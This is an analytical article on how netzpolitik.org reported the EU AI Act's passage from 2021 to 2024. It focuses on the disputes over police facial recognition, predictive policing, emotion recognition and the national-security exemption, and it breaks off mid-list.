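# netzpolitik.org's reporting on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

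## The news site and the law it covered

netzpolitik.org is a German-language news site with an office in Berlin. It reports on digital policy, which takes in state surveillance, data protection and the regulation of the internet. Readers' donations pay for nearly all of its work, and it openly takes the side of digital civil liberties. Between 2021 and 2024 its reporters covered the making of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in German the *KI-Verordnung*). The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the governments of the member states gave it their final approval in May 2024. The three years between saw a long argument over what police forces may do with the technology.

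### The site, its money and its stance

Markus Beckedahl started netzpolitik.org as a blog. Some accounts date the launch to 2002, but the site uses 2004 as its founding year. It marked its twentieth anniversary in September 2024 with a one-day conference in Berlin, where heise online's *Build networks! Netzpolitik.org celebrates 20 years with a conference* described the mood as "more militant than resigned". Beckedahl ran the site until 2022, about halfway through the AI Act negotiations, and Anna Biselli and Daniel Leisegang have edited it together since then. A non-profit association, netzpolitik.org e. V., publishes the site.

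The association publishes its accounts every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in 228,638 euros, of which donors gave 218,843, just under 96 per cent, according to *Unsere Einnahmen und Ausgaben und Druck im Kessel* (2026). The rest came from sources such as the web shop, fees for the use of articles in press reviews, and interest. Donations for the year to date were 222 euros above plan, but only because of a single gift of 15,000 euros in September. The association spent 297,053 euros that quarter, about 68,000 more than it took in, and in November the site opened an appeal titled *Uns fehlen noch 477.000 Euro!* (2026), "We are still 477,000 euros short".

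Those figures are from two years after the AI Act became law, but the site's reliance on donations is older than the law. *Journalistische Objektivität* (2016), an interview with Beckedahl in the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu, already discussed it. The site has no advertising or paywall. Donations free a newsroom from advertisers and ministries, but they probably also influence its coverage, since people who give money to a campaign against surveillance are unlikely to be pleased by an article in favour of it.

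"We do not say that we are neutral," netzpolitik.org's editors write on their donation page, *Spenden* (2023), where they also promise journalism that keeps to the facts. In the interview with forum.lu, Beckedahl said that German journalists recite objectivity like a mantra, while he and his colleagues consider it an illusion and do not claim it. They are guided by the German press code and report, in his word, subjectively, from the standpoint of digital civil rights. He added that a conservative version of the same journalism would belong in the politics pages of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a centre-right daily, and that its demands would be the opposite of what he and his colleagues want to achieve.

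Readers therefore can't expect an even hearing of the interior ministries' case from netzpolitik.org. A stance of this kind mostly affects which stories a newsroom picks and which experts it calls, and does not necessarily make the facts wrong. When the site's reporters obtain an official document, they tend to publish it with the article, which helps outsiders check the facts. In a statement that appears in Techdirt's *Yes, German Authorities Are Pushing Treason Charges Against Netzpolitik* (2015), Beckedahl joked that there was still enough disk space, and said it was part of the site's philosophy that readers should be able to inform themselves from the original source and so "scrutinise us and our reporting". The site still gives much the same reason in its 2026 accounts.

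Giving readers the source document is a real concession for a newsroom that openly takes a side, because opponents can use it to show that a report misread it. Readers can check whether the reporter summarised the document fairly, but they cannot tell from it which other documents or people the reporter left out.

### The treason investigation of 2015

The best-known test of the site's practice of publishing internal documents came in 2015, with two articles unrelated to AI. They ran in February and April and covered the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence agency. One revealed a secret budget for analysing internet content in bulk, and the other revealed a new unit for monitoring people online. The site published the internal papers along with the articles.

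At first, investigators seemed to be looking for the source of the leak and treating the journalists only as witnesses. Then, at the end of July, a letter arrived from the Federal Attorney General, who was investigating Beckedahl, his colleague Andre Meister and an "unknown source" for treason, as The Intercept (2015) reported. The site published the news itself under the headline *Suspicion of Treason*.

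The case collapsed in under two weeks. On 4 August the justice minister, Heiko Maas, forced the Attorney General, Harald Range, into retirement. Six days later Range's acting successor, Gerhard Altvater, closed the investigation. According to DW's *'Netzpolitik' treason probe dropped* (2015), he and the Justice Ministry had concluded "that the content published was not a state secret" under the criminal code.

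That finding covered only two particular sets of papers and did not give the site a general licence to print whatever it obtains. But the affair made the site well known. Beckedahl told Peteranderl (2018) for a magazine profile that it had received little attention before 2015 and that other journalists had thought of it as "something with the internet", but then they all had to look up its name. Drafts of an EU law are also far less sensitive than an intelligence budget, so a newsroom that had been through the 2015 affair had little reason to hesitate over publishing them.

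The site's main writers on the AI Act were Alexander Fanta, Chris Köver and Maximilian Henning. Fanta and Köver also conducted the interviews for an October 2021 podcast on police use of AI. *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Fanta, Köver and Dinges, presents the podcast with a full transcript.

### How an EU law is made

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission sends the proposal to the European Parliament, which represents voters, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Each first decides what it wants to change, and both must approve the law for it to pass.

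In the Council the work begins among officials from the national ministries, who go through the text article by article. Disputes they cannot settle go up to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and then to the ministers, who agree on a common position known as a "general approach". In Parliament a committee does the detailed work under a rapporteur, the member in charge of the file. The AI Act had two committees and two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee. The full Parliament then votes on its negotiating position. (Parliament also passes resolutions, which bind nobody and are not a step in this procedure. It was one of these that prompted the 2021 podcast.)

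At this point there are three public versions of the law. Small teams from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, to agree on a single text. They usually work from a table that shows the three versions side by side, with a further column where they fill in the compromise. For a long law this takes several meetings over months. The last meeting on the AI Act lasted 38 hours, according to a statement by Thierry Breton, then the responsible Commissioner, reprinted in IEU Monitoring (2024).

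The deal then goes back for approval. The ambassadors check it, Parliament votes, lawyers and translators tidy the wording in all the official languages, and the Council formally adopts the result. The law enters into force twenty days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal. These last steps are public, but amending the text this late would reopen a deal that took months to negotiate, so in practice Parliament and the Council either accept or reject it as a whole.

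Leaked papers are useful to reporters because the public otherwise sees only the opening positions and, months later, the outcome. The press learns about the negotiations in between mainly from the participants, who each have an interest in how the story sounds. A government may publicly support strict limits on surveillance while its diplomats privately ask for exceptions. A leaked negotiating paper shows the exact wording of such a request while outsiders can still object.

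Parliament's position of June 2023 and the final AI Act both ban predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur, but the bans are worded differently, which a press release or short news item can obscure. Parliament's version covered systems that draw on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The final law bans a system only when it rests "solely" on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics, according to the release carried by IEU Monitoring. A police force that feeds one further kind of information into the same software could therefore argue that the ban no longer applies.

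Leaked papers are also limited as evidence, because they record what one party wanted on one day, and the negotiators may have changed their positions within hours. This applies to the December 2023 Council document that netzpolitik.org published in full.

### The four risk tiers

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and attaches heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary in a journal of European criminal law, sets out the four tiers of the 2021 proposal with examples:

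- **Prohibited.** Nobody may use the system. The standard example is "social scoring" by governments, in which the state grades citizens by their behaviour.
- **High-risk.** The system is legal, but its makers and users have to meet strict conditions. AI for border control belongs here.
- **Subject to transparency duties.** People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, as with a chatbot.
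- **Largely unregulated.** The AI Act adds no duties. A spam filter is the usual case.

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems under certain conditions, though many readers will take the label for something close to a ban. Those who build or use such a system must assess and reduce its risks, keep logs of its use, make sure that it is accurate and have a human oversee it. Meeting these conditions may be expensive and tedious, but a police force with a budget and a legal department can do it. A system in the prohibited tier stays banned even if it meets these conditions, unless the law itself provides an exception.

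Suppose someone steals a bicycle outside a railway station. May the police use software to compare the thief's face in recorded camera footage with a database? The AI Act calls this remote biometric identification, and this case is retrospective because the police would search the footage afterwards instead of watching people live.

The Commission's proposal would have let police use retrospective biometric identification to investigate a bicycle theft if they met the conditions for high-risk systems. eucrim notes that the proposal classed all remote biometric identification as at least high-risk. In June 2023 Parliament voted to prohibit retrospective identification. SCL lists it among the bans without qualification, but Parliament's amendment left a narrow exception for serious crimes, with a judge's approval, which would not have covered a stolen bicycle. The final law put retrospective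 identification back among the high-risk uses. Parliament's release mentions two conditions, a judicial authorisation and a link to a criminal offence, so police could again use it to investigate a theft if they had that authorisation.

Live identification software scans people as they walk past a camera. The release describes police use of it as prohibited in principle, but lists exceptions for purposes such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Police need prior authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, and limits on time and place apply. What police may do therefore depends on the exceptions as well as the tier, and negotiators who could not move a system out of the prohibited tier could still try to add exceptions.

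Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, do not fit the tiers, because they can serve thousands of purposes and nobody can rank them by use before someone has used them. Parliament wrote duties for such models into its 2023 position, and the final law has separate rules for what it calls general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

### Chronology

| Date | Step |
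|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position: 499 for, 28 against, 93 abstentions (SCL) |
| 8–9 December 2023 | The negotiators reach a political deal at the end of the last trilogue |
| 2 February 2024 | The member states' ambassadors approve the agreed text |
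| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the law: 523 for, 46 against, 49 abstentions (IEU Monitoring) |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council formally adopts the law |

Almost eight weeks passed between the political deal and the ambassadors' approval of a written text. Journalists who reported the deal on 9 December worked from press conferences and whatever documents they could obtain.

The law that came out of the trilogue gave the police more leeway than Parliament's June 2023 position, yet it won 24 more votes in Parliament than that position had. Abstentions fell by almost half, while votes against rose from 28 to 46. The totals do not show who changed sides or why. Some members may have liked the looser police rules, and others may have disliked them but still preferred this law to none.

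## The dispute over police use of AI, 2021 to 2023

### A ban with exceptions

In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions listed in the same article. Police could still scan passers-by where "strictly necessary" to look for particular victims of crime, such as missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find a suspect. The legal scholar Ni Loideain (2021) quotes these exceptions under the heading "No ban on law enforcement use of live facial recognition".

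The exception for suspects was the widest. It covered offences on the European Arrest Warrant list, which runs from murder and terrorism to fraud and product piracy, if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police needed permission from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they could start scanning and request it afterwards.

The ban did not apply to private companies. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023), in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, asked why the European Commission seemed to trust companies more than the police. Part of the answer is that data protection law already covers companies. In a reply to members of Parliament, the Commission said this law prohibits remote biometric identification in principle and allows it only under very specific conditions.

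The proposed AI Act drew objections from opposing sides. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities recommended a general ban on the automated recognition of people in public places. That month, some governments told a meeting of justice and interior ministers that they wanted a separate law for the police, according to Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, the second of whom attended. Few other governments supported the idea. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups campaigning for a full ban, considered the proposed Act far too weak. In *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance*, EDRi complained that it left most such surveillance legal.

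### The podcast of October 2021

In episode 239 of netzpolitik.org's podcast, Fanta and colleagues discussed police use of AI with EDRi staff members Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska. The occasion was the European Parliament's resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, which passed on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248.

The episode's title calls this resolution the "AI Act of the EU Parliament", and the presenter, Serafin Dinges, opens by saying that it is about "the so-called AI Act". Both are wrong, because the resolution was about AI in criminal justice and Parliament had not yet taken a position on the AI Act. Fanta then correctly explains that the resolution has no legal effect, though people expect it to shape later decisions. Fanta also says that Parliament will settle its position on the actual law "in a few months", but it took twenty months.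 The written introduction also calls the resolution non-binding, but it confuses law enforcement with the prison system, as a reader pointed out in the comments.

Dinges also oversimplifies by saying that Parliament wants to ban face recognition. Members called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places. For other police uses of face identification, such as checking a suspect's photograph against a database, they asked only for a moratorium until there was evidence that the systems were unbiased and necessary, and they exempted the identification of crime victims from it. In the podcast, Fanta mentions a moratorium only as the weaker demand of an earlier vote, so a listener would not learn that the new resolution also contained one.

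Jakubowska said on the podcast that "certain minorities in the parliament" had tried to water the text down, which understated the opposition. Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reports that members of the European People's Party, a centre-right group that was the largest in Parliament, had tabled amendments to remove the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. More than a third of the members who took part in the final vote opposed the resolution.

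#### Predictive policing

Chander's main example was from the Netherlands, where the authorities used software to assess whether young people might become criminals. The data included school absences, whether a child's mother was single, and whether the family lived in a high-crime area. The last item introduces police bias, because an area counts as high-crime when police have made many arrests there, partly as a result of patrolling it so heavily. If the software sends them back, they will make more arrests, and next year's data will seem to confirm the forecast. Chander added that such systems look for burglaries and street fights and ignore financial crime, so they mostly identify poor people as suspects. She said that police profiled children as young as 14, some of them several times a week.

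Parliament accepted this argument. Members wrote in the resolution that the data behind such forecasts "reflects ongoing surveillance priorities". They had also visited the United States in February 2020, where the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, said they had given up predictive policing because it discriminated and did not work. In the resolution, members credited this change with a fall in crime. That claim seems weak, since crime rates rise and fall for many reasons.

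A developer might reduce the bias a little by training the software on victims' reports instead of arrests, or by leaving out the neighbourhood. But Chander also asked whether police should make decisions about people based on things that have not happened yet, and better data would not settle that question. Even an accurate forecast would put a 14-year-old under police attention for a crime he has not committed and may never commit.

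#### Lie detection at borders

iBorderCtrl was a research project with EU funding that tried to detect lies at the border. Before the trip, a traveller answered a computer's questions in front of a webcam while software analysed 38 "microgestures", tiny movements of the face. The project ran tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Jakubowska said that there was no scientific basis for this, and that even if there were, it would be wrong to use it on migrants, who need a procedure that they can understand and contest. She also criticised the secrecy around the project, over which Patrick Breyer, a member of Parliament for the Pirate Party, had taken the Commission to court.

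Parliament criticised both the science and the funding more cautiously than Jakubowska did. Members called the validity of such technology "contested" and expressed "strong concern" about iBorderCtrl. They asked the Commission to stop funding biometric research likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance in public places. That arguably does not cover a lie detector used in a private webcam interview.

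#### Who has to prove what

Some in Parliament and industry wanted to try the technology first and regulate it later. Jakubowska said the resolution reversed this order: "You need to prove that this thing is not going to harm people", and if you can't, it should be banned.

Parliament asked for something more modest than this standard, which no police tool could meet if taken literally. Before police deploy any AI system, somebody would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and, where possible, publish the assessment. Face identification was the only technology that members said police should not use until the evidence was available. Parliament's version is easier to defend because the police, not the people scanned, hold the data on how well a system works.

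#### A law modelled on product safety

Jakubowska credited the Commission with attempting something "incredibly difficult", but thought it had started from the wrong kind of law. The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU rules for consumer products. According to Commission slides, the maker has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and for remote biometric identification an outside body has to check this first.

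Testing a product can find defects, such as a face recognition system that keeps confusing people. But a system that never confused anybody would pass every test, and police could still use it to record the name of everyone at a demonstration. The harm here comes from who uses the system and on whom, so making it more accurate can make the harm worse. The Commission's proposal partly dealt with this, since its ban on live identification is a rule about use. For everything in the high-risk tier, though, this objection seems to be the right standard for judging the law.

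The German government partly conceded the point in August 2023, in a written answer to the opposition party Die Linke. It defended product regulation as the law's basic approach and saw no reason to depart from the usual system of market checks. But it also said it was arguing for rights for the people affected, "in deviation from classic product regulation" (Bundesregierung, 2023).

Jakubowska went further and said that parts of the proposal could amount to deregulation because they undermined existing protections. The Commission denied this in its reply to members of Parliament, saying that the AI Act was supposed to add to data protection law and leave it intact. The podcast does not mention this defence.

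#### Industry's access to lawmakers

Asked whether industry had influenced the draft, Chander said that large technology companies spend far more on lobbying than civil society can and get more meetings with the Commission. She cited figures collected by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. She saw the companies' influence in the proposal's repeated promises not to hold back innovation, and in the argument that strict rules would make Europe lose to China.

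Meetings and money show that companies had the opportunity to influence the law, but not which sentences changed, and Chander did not name any. The argument also does not explain the police exceptions very well, because interior ministries had their own reasons to want them. Her other point about companies seems stronger. When a private firm designs a predictive policing system, it decides which data to use and how to calculate the risk, and voters have no good way to challenge those decisions.

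The interviewers rarely pressed their guests. Jakubowska said, for instance, that the faces of people in Germany who go in and out of gay bars are "used to identify and track them". This would be a scandal if true as stated, but she named no city or source, and nobody in the episode asked for one.

### The case for police use

The podcast has no guest from a police force, a ministry or the Commission, and no critic of the resolution. But the resolution itself includes some of the arguments for police use. Members wrote that AI may help against money laundering, terrorist financing and the sexual abuse of children online, and that police already use face recognition to identify victims of trafficking. In its reply, the Commission mentioned missing children and imminent terrorist threats.

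The German government argued that if police already have a recording of a crime, EU law should not stop them from using software to identify the people in it. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* gives the investigations after New Year's Eve in Berlin as an example of where police could use this technique. They can compare pictures of unknown suspects with a federal database of 3.6 million people's faces. The government added that any such search in Germany needs a legal basis compatible with the constitution.

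This argument is much stronger for recorded footage than for live scanning. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day, police are looking for one of them, and the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand. Police would get about a hundred false alerts and at most one correct one. Parliament made the same point in its resolution, without this calculation. An investigator with a recording can take an afternoon to rule out false matches, while an officer at the station has to decide before the train leaves whether to stop somebody. But if police are looking for a kidnapped child, most people might accept a hundred mistaken checks.

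The official documents list the purposes for which police might want the technology, but give no figures for how many missing children or terrorists it has found. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas call retrospective identification a "long-standing successful forensic tool" and give no figures either.

### The governments' position and the German promise

The ministers adopted the Council's position unanimously on 6 December 2022. They kept the Commission's ban on live identification along with its exceptions, and made several changes in favour of the police:

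- Police could also scan for suspects in other crimes, if national law punished them with at least five years in prison.
- Police would not have to tell people that they were using emotion recognition on them in a criminal investigation.
- Public authorities would have to register the high-risk systems they use in an EU database, but police, border and asylum authorities would not. People could therefore look up a job centre's software but not a police force's.
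- Normally, two people would have to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acted on it. Authorities in policing, migration, border control and asylum could skip this where the law considered it disproportionate.

Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas report the first two changes, and the German government reported the other two in its answer. The Council also extended the rules on live identification to private bodies that act on behalf of the police. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas conclude that the Council's position did not differ meaningfully from the Commission's. That is roughly true of live identification, but the exemptions from registration and from the second check would have made it harder to notice when police use of AI went wrong.

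Germany voted for the Council's draft, although its governing parties, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal FDP, had written in their 2021 coalition agreement that biometric recognition in public spaces was "to be excluded under European law". A month before the Council's decision, 24 organisations reminded them of this in an open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022). The letter listed four gaps in the draft: the ban covered only live identification, it bound only the police and those acting for them, it had too many exceptions, and a government could avoid the whole law by invoking national security.

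The letter and a German government position paper are both dated 8 November 2022. In the position paper, the government told the Council that retrospective identification "must not be excluded under European law", for example when police evaluate evidence. The civil rights group Digitalcourage published the paper in January 2023, and BASIC thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) reported it as a breach of the coalition agreement.

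The government denied this in its answer of August 2023. It said that the agreement rejects biometric recording "for surveillance purposes" and that searching through evidence is different. The agreement does contain that phrase, but the government did not address the sentence about excluding biometric recognition under European law, which its own position paper contradicts almost word for word. That sentence could be read as not covering a search at a police computer, because the search does not take place "in public spaces" even if the camera was there, but most voters probably did not understand it that way.

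Germany was still stricter than most other governments. It opposed live identification, and its paper called for bans on lie detectors and on software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*, citing the news outlet Euractiv, placed Germany closer to Parliament's negotiators than to the rest of the Council. In August 2023, however, Die Linke asked whether emotion recognition should be legal as a high-risk use, and the government said it had not yet decided.

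### Parliament's vote of June 2023

On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted a position on the AI Act that banned live identification in public places, with no exception for the police, even for missing children or terrorist attacks. The result had been in some doubt because a deal between the political groups had collapsed late the week before, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Lawmakers Vote to Limit AI Use, Ban Public Face-Scanning* (2023). Fanta had said in the podcast that Parliament was moving towards rejecting face recognition completely, and he was right about live scanning.

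Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023) reports that members also banned systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. They banned emotion recognition by police as well. But a ban on automated surveillance of how people behave in public failed by 277 votes to 306, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) still called the vote the biggest achievement of its campaign to date.

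Parliament's exception for retrospective identification required a judge's permission and covered only targeted searches involving crimes on a short list in the EU treaties, which includes terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking, corruption and organised crime. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas objected that a suspect could escape while police waited for the judge. Parliament could have met this objection by letting police seek permission afterwards in an emergency, as the Commission had proposed for live scanning.

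The list itself is harder to defend. It does not include murder, so even with a judge's permission, police could not have used the software to identify a man who killed his neighbour in front of a security camera if he had no link to terrorism or organised crime. They could have used it to look for someone who forged credit cards. Parliament had borrowed a list meant to define the crimes on which the EU may set common minimum rules, and that list does not reflect how serious the crimes are.

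Negotiations with the Council were due to start on the day of the vote. Henning reported for netzpolitik.org in *The Member States' Wish List* that the governments did not accept Parliament's bans and in December 2023 were still asking for emotion recognition and the analysis of recorded video.

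## The Council's demands of December 2023, published in full

Soon after the last trilogue ended, netzpolitik.org published a paper that the Council had presented to Parliament's negotiators during the talks. It proposed wording mostly for Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* summarised the main demands in German, with the paper's text underneath, and the site also ran an English version. Publication came too late to affect the political deal, but officials still had weeks of legal drafting ahead.

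The paper's heading, "Prohibitions – final deal", is misleading, because this was an offer that Parliament had not accepted. "Wish list", the term in Henning's headline, is not quite right either. Many clauses carry a note on their origin, and several are marked as a "draft agreement" or a Commission compromise. The paper also included concessions, namely bans in some form on biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, predictive policing and the scraping of face images, none of which had been in the Council's position of December 2022. Henning writes that most of the demands were close to that position, which is truer of the exceptions than of the bans.

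### The first session: foundation models

Before the talks, observers had worried more about foundation models than about the police. In November 2023 the governments of Italy, France and Germany proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Developers would have to publish a "model card" for each model, listing details such as its size, intended use, limits and security test results. They would face no sanctions at first. If they kept breaking the code and did not correct the problem, sanctions could follow after an observation period and a further study.

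The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI, not in the technology. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the strict rules could therefore apply to the ChatGPT app but not to GPT-4, the model behind it. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe needed this approach to play "in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The governments also had companies to protect. Germany was championing the start-up Aleph Alpha, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was leading the lobbying for its French counterpart, Mistral.

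Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy" in a statement carried by ANSA (2023). Parliament's objection was more practical. Members thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole burden to smaller companies, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv. This seems right, because a small firm that builds a hiring tool on GPT-4 cannot inspect the training data or repair the model, but would be responsible for the result. The three governments partly conceded this by demanding model cards, since only a model's developer can write one.

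Henning reports that the negotiators apparently settled this question at their first sitting. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* confirms this, describing a provisional agreement after an initial 22-hour session from Wednesday 6 to Thursday 7 December. All developers would have to publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models would also have to test them, monitor systemic risks and report energy consumption. Codes of conduct remained, but as an addition to the rules.

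Neither side was happy. The German industry association Bitkom (2023) complained that the AI Act now regulated a technology regardless of its use, and that lawmakers had written most of the requirements into the law itself, where they would be hard to update. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on automated decision-making, called the same provisions "rather minimal" in the group's *AI Act deal*. France kept looking for allies against them until shortly before the ambassadors' vote in February 2024. The French interior ministry was among the ministries that opposed this resistance and, Bertuzzi writes, was satisfied with the exceptions for the police.

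### The second session: who gave way

Those exceptions took up most of the remaining time. An official who was in the room told Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann that negotiators were "exhausted" when they started on the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks (*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, 2025).

Henning cites Euractiv for his account of how individual negotiators acted. According to that account, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, and Iratxe García Pérez, the president of the Social Democratic group, supported the Council's demands at least for a while. Brando Benifei, the other rapporteur, opposed them, and Parliament's side eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans. Henning hedges all of this with "it seems". He adds that García Pérez's party governed Spain and "was obviously interested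 in presenting a successful compromise". This is plausible because Spain was chairing the Council at the time, but it is Henning's inference and does not explain Tudorache's support.

The article also leaves out that both rapporteurs had already offered exceptions for finding the victims of certain major crimes and for locating suspects, in a compromise paper described in Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook's law enforcement section*. Parliament's complete ban on live identification was therefore probably lost before the last trilogue began. Governments won on several points, although Benifei said afterwards that those wanting more freedom to control and profile citizens had met "an insurmountable wall", as ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023) reported.

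### Sorting people and reading their emotions

The paper would have banned software that sorts people by race, political opinion, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation, unless the characteristic had "a direct link with a specific crime or threat". A note in brackets gives religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples.

The French government had explained this wish two weeks earlier. In a document that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, it asked to remain able to search for someone who shows a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, when that person is involved in violent extremism. This is a weak argument for the exception. Software that looks for badges arguably does not categorise people by biometric data, because a badge is not part of the body. And to find one extremist by religion, the software would have to guess the religion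 of everyone else in the picture, including people with no link to the crime.

Henning reports that Parliament seemed to have won on this point, which was only partly right. The adopted law, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), drops the exception for a link to a crime, but its ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues conclude that the police are free to use such systems. The clause may cover only the sorting of images that the police already hold, but its wording is loose enough for a police lawyer to argue for the wider reading.

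The Council's paper proposed banning emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the adopted wording of Article 5 is nearly identical. Henning's provisional report of this outcome was correct. Denmark's ambassador had argued in November 2023 that a ban must be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.

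That argument does not address the doubts Henning mentions about whether the technology works. An employer may not use software to check whether a cashier is bored, but a border officer may use such software on an asylum seeker, who has far more to lose from a wrong reading. A lie detector like iBorderCtrl therefore counts as high-risk and remains legal.

### Predictive policing and scraping

The Council's paper would have banned police from putting someone under criminal investigation "solely based on the prediction" of an AI system, with no reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts and no meaningful human assessment. The ban would have applied only if all of these conditions were met, so police might have avoided it by having an officer look at the prediction and give it some thought.

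The ban also applied only to opening an investigation. Police could have given every teenager in a city a risk score and sent officers to visit those with the highest scores, as long as nobody opened a case. The Dutch scheme that Sarah Chander described in the 2021 podcast would probably have fallen outside the ban for this reason.

The adopted ban improves on the Council's wording because it covers the prediction itself when that prediction rests solely on profiling or on someone's personality traits. It does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

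Spain had the most direct interest in predictive policing. Its ambassador called it "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement" at a meeting in October 2023, and Maggiore and colleagues write that Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries to admit using it. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also spoke against a complete ban. Police in New York, however, had told members of Parliament that predictive policing did not work.

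The Council's paper included a ban on scraping, the mass collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database, as Parliament had asked. A phrase in brackets, "in line with EU data protection law", might have let a company argue that lawful scraping was still allowed, but it is not in the adopted text. Henning's summary omits this item, perhaps because it does not fit well into a list of what governments wanted to push through.

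### Live identification

The longest part of the paper dealt with live identification by the police. It allowed three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a person in connection with a listed offence, if national law punished it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

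The threshold refers to the maximum sentence a court could impose, not the one the suspect would get. Police would need a judge's permission, but in urgent cases they could start scanning first and request it within 48 hours. If the judge refused, they would have to stop at once and delete the results.

The Council had already narrowed its demands since 2022, when its position covered all 32 offences on the European Arrest Warrant list and other serious crimes. The new paper listed only 19 offences. At a meeting in late November, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary had still pushed for a wider scope, and Greece had wanted prisons and border zones excluded from any ban.

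The European Commission's *Annex II* page gives the list in the adopted law, which has 16 offences. A comparison with the Council's paper shows that three are missing:

- computer crime
- arson
- trafficking in cultural goods

The other 16 are the same apart from small changes such as "or" for "and".

Under the change, police may not scan a station for a man who set fire to an empty warehouse, unless they can treat the fire as sabotage, terrorism or another listed offence. They may, however, scan for someone suspected of "environmental crime", which could range from illegal logging to dumping waste, if national law allows a four-year sentence.

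Other changes are at least as important as the shorter list. The Council's wording covered any "natural person" sought for an investigation, which could include a witness, while the adopted law covers only suspects and convicted offenders. The adopted law also cut the 48 hours to 24. In an emergency, the Council's paper would have let police start before assessing the effects on fundamental rights, while the adopted law lets them delay only the registration of the system. But the adopted law is looser in adding missing persons to the first purpose and in accepting permission from an independent administrative authority as well as from a judge.

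### National security and relief from oversight

The Council's paper opens with limits on the law's scope. The AI Act would not affect member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" that a government entrusted with the work, and it would not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. Henning's summary does not discuss this clause, although it potentially matters more than any item in Article 5, because a system outside the law's scope is exempt from its bans as well as its paperwork.

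France had fought for this since at least November 2022, when its representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments later expressed support. They had a legal argument, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But the adopted law goes further than the Council's paper, because it also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. GMF's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* points out that the exemption extends to outside contractors.

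Maggiore and colleagues warn that police with national security concerns could now freely target a climate demonstration with AI surveillance. That seems too strong, because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for national security. If police also use the system to look for thieves, the AI Act still applies to it. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer they interviewed, adds that an exception does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. But a government decides what it calls national security, and the authorities that supervise the AI Act have no clear way to check a system that the government has declared exempt.

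The last part of the paper relieved the police of several duties. Besides the exemption from the second human check on a biometric match, which the Council had wanted since 2022, the paper had these clauses:

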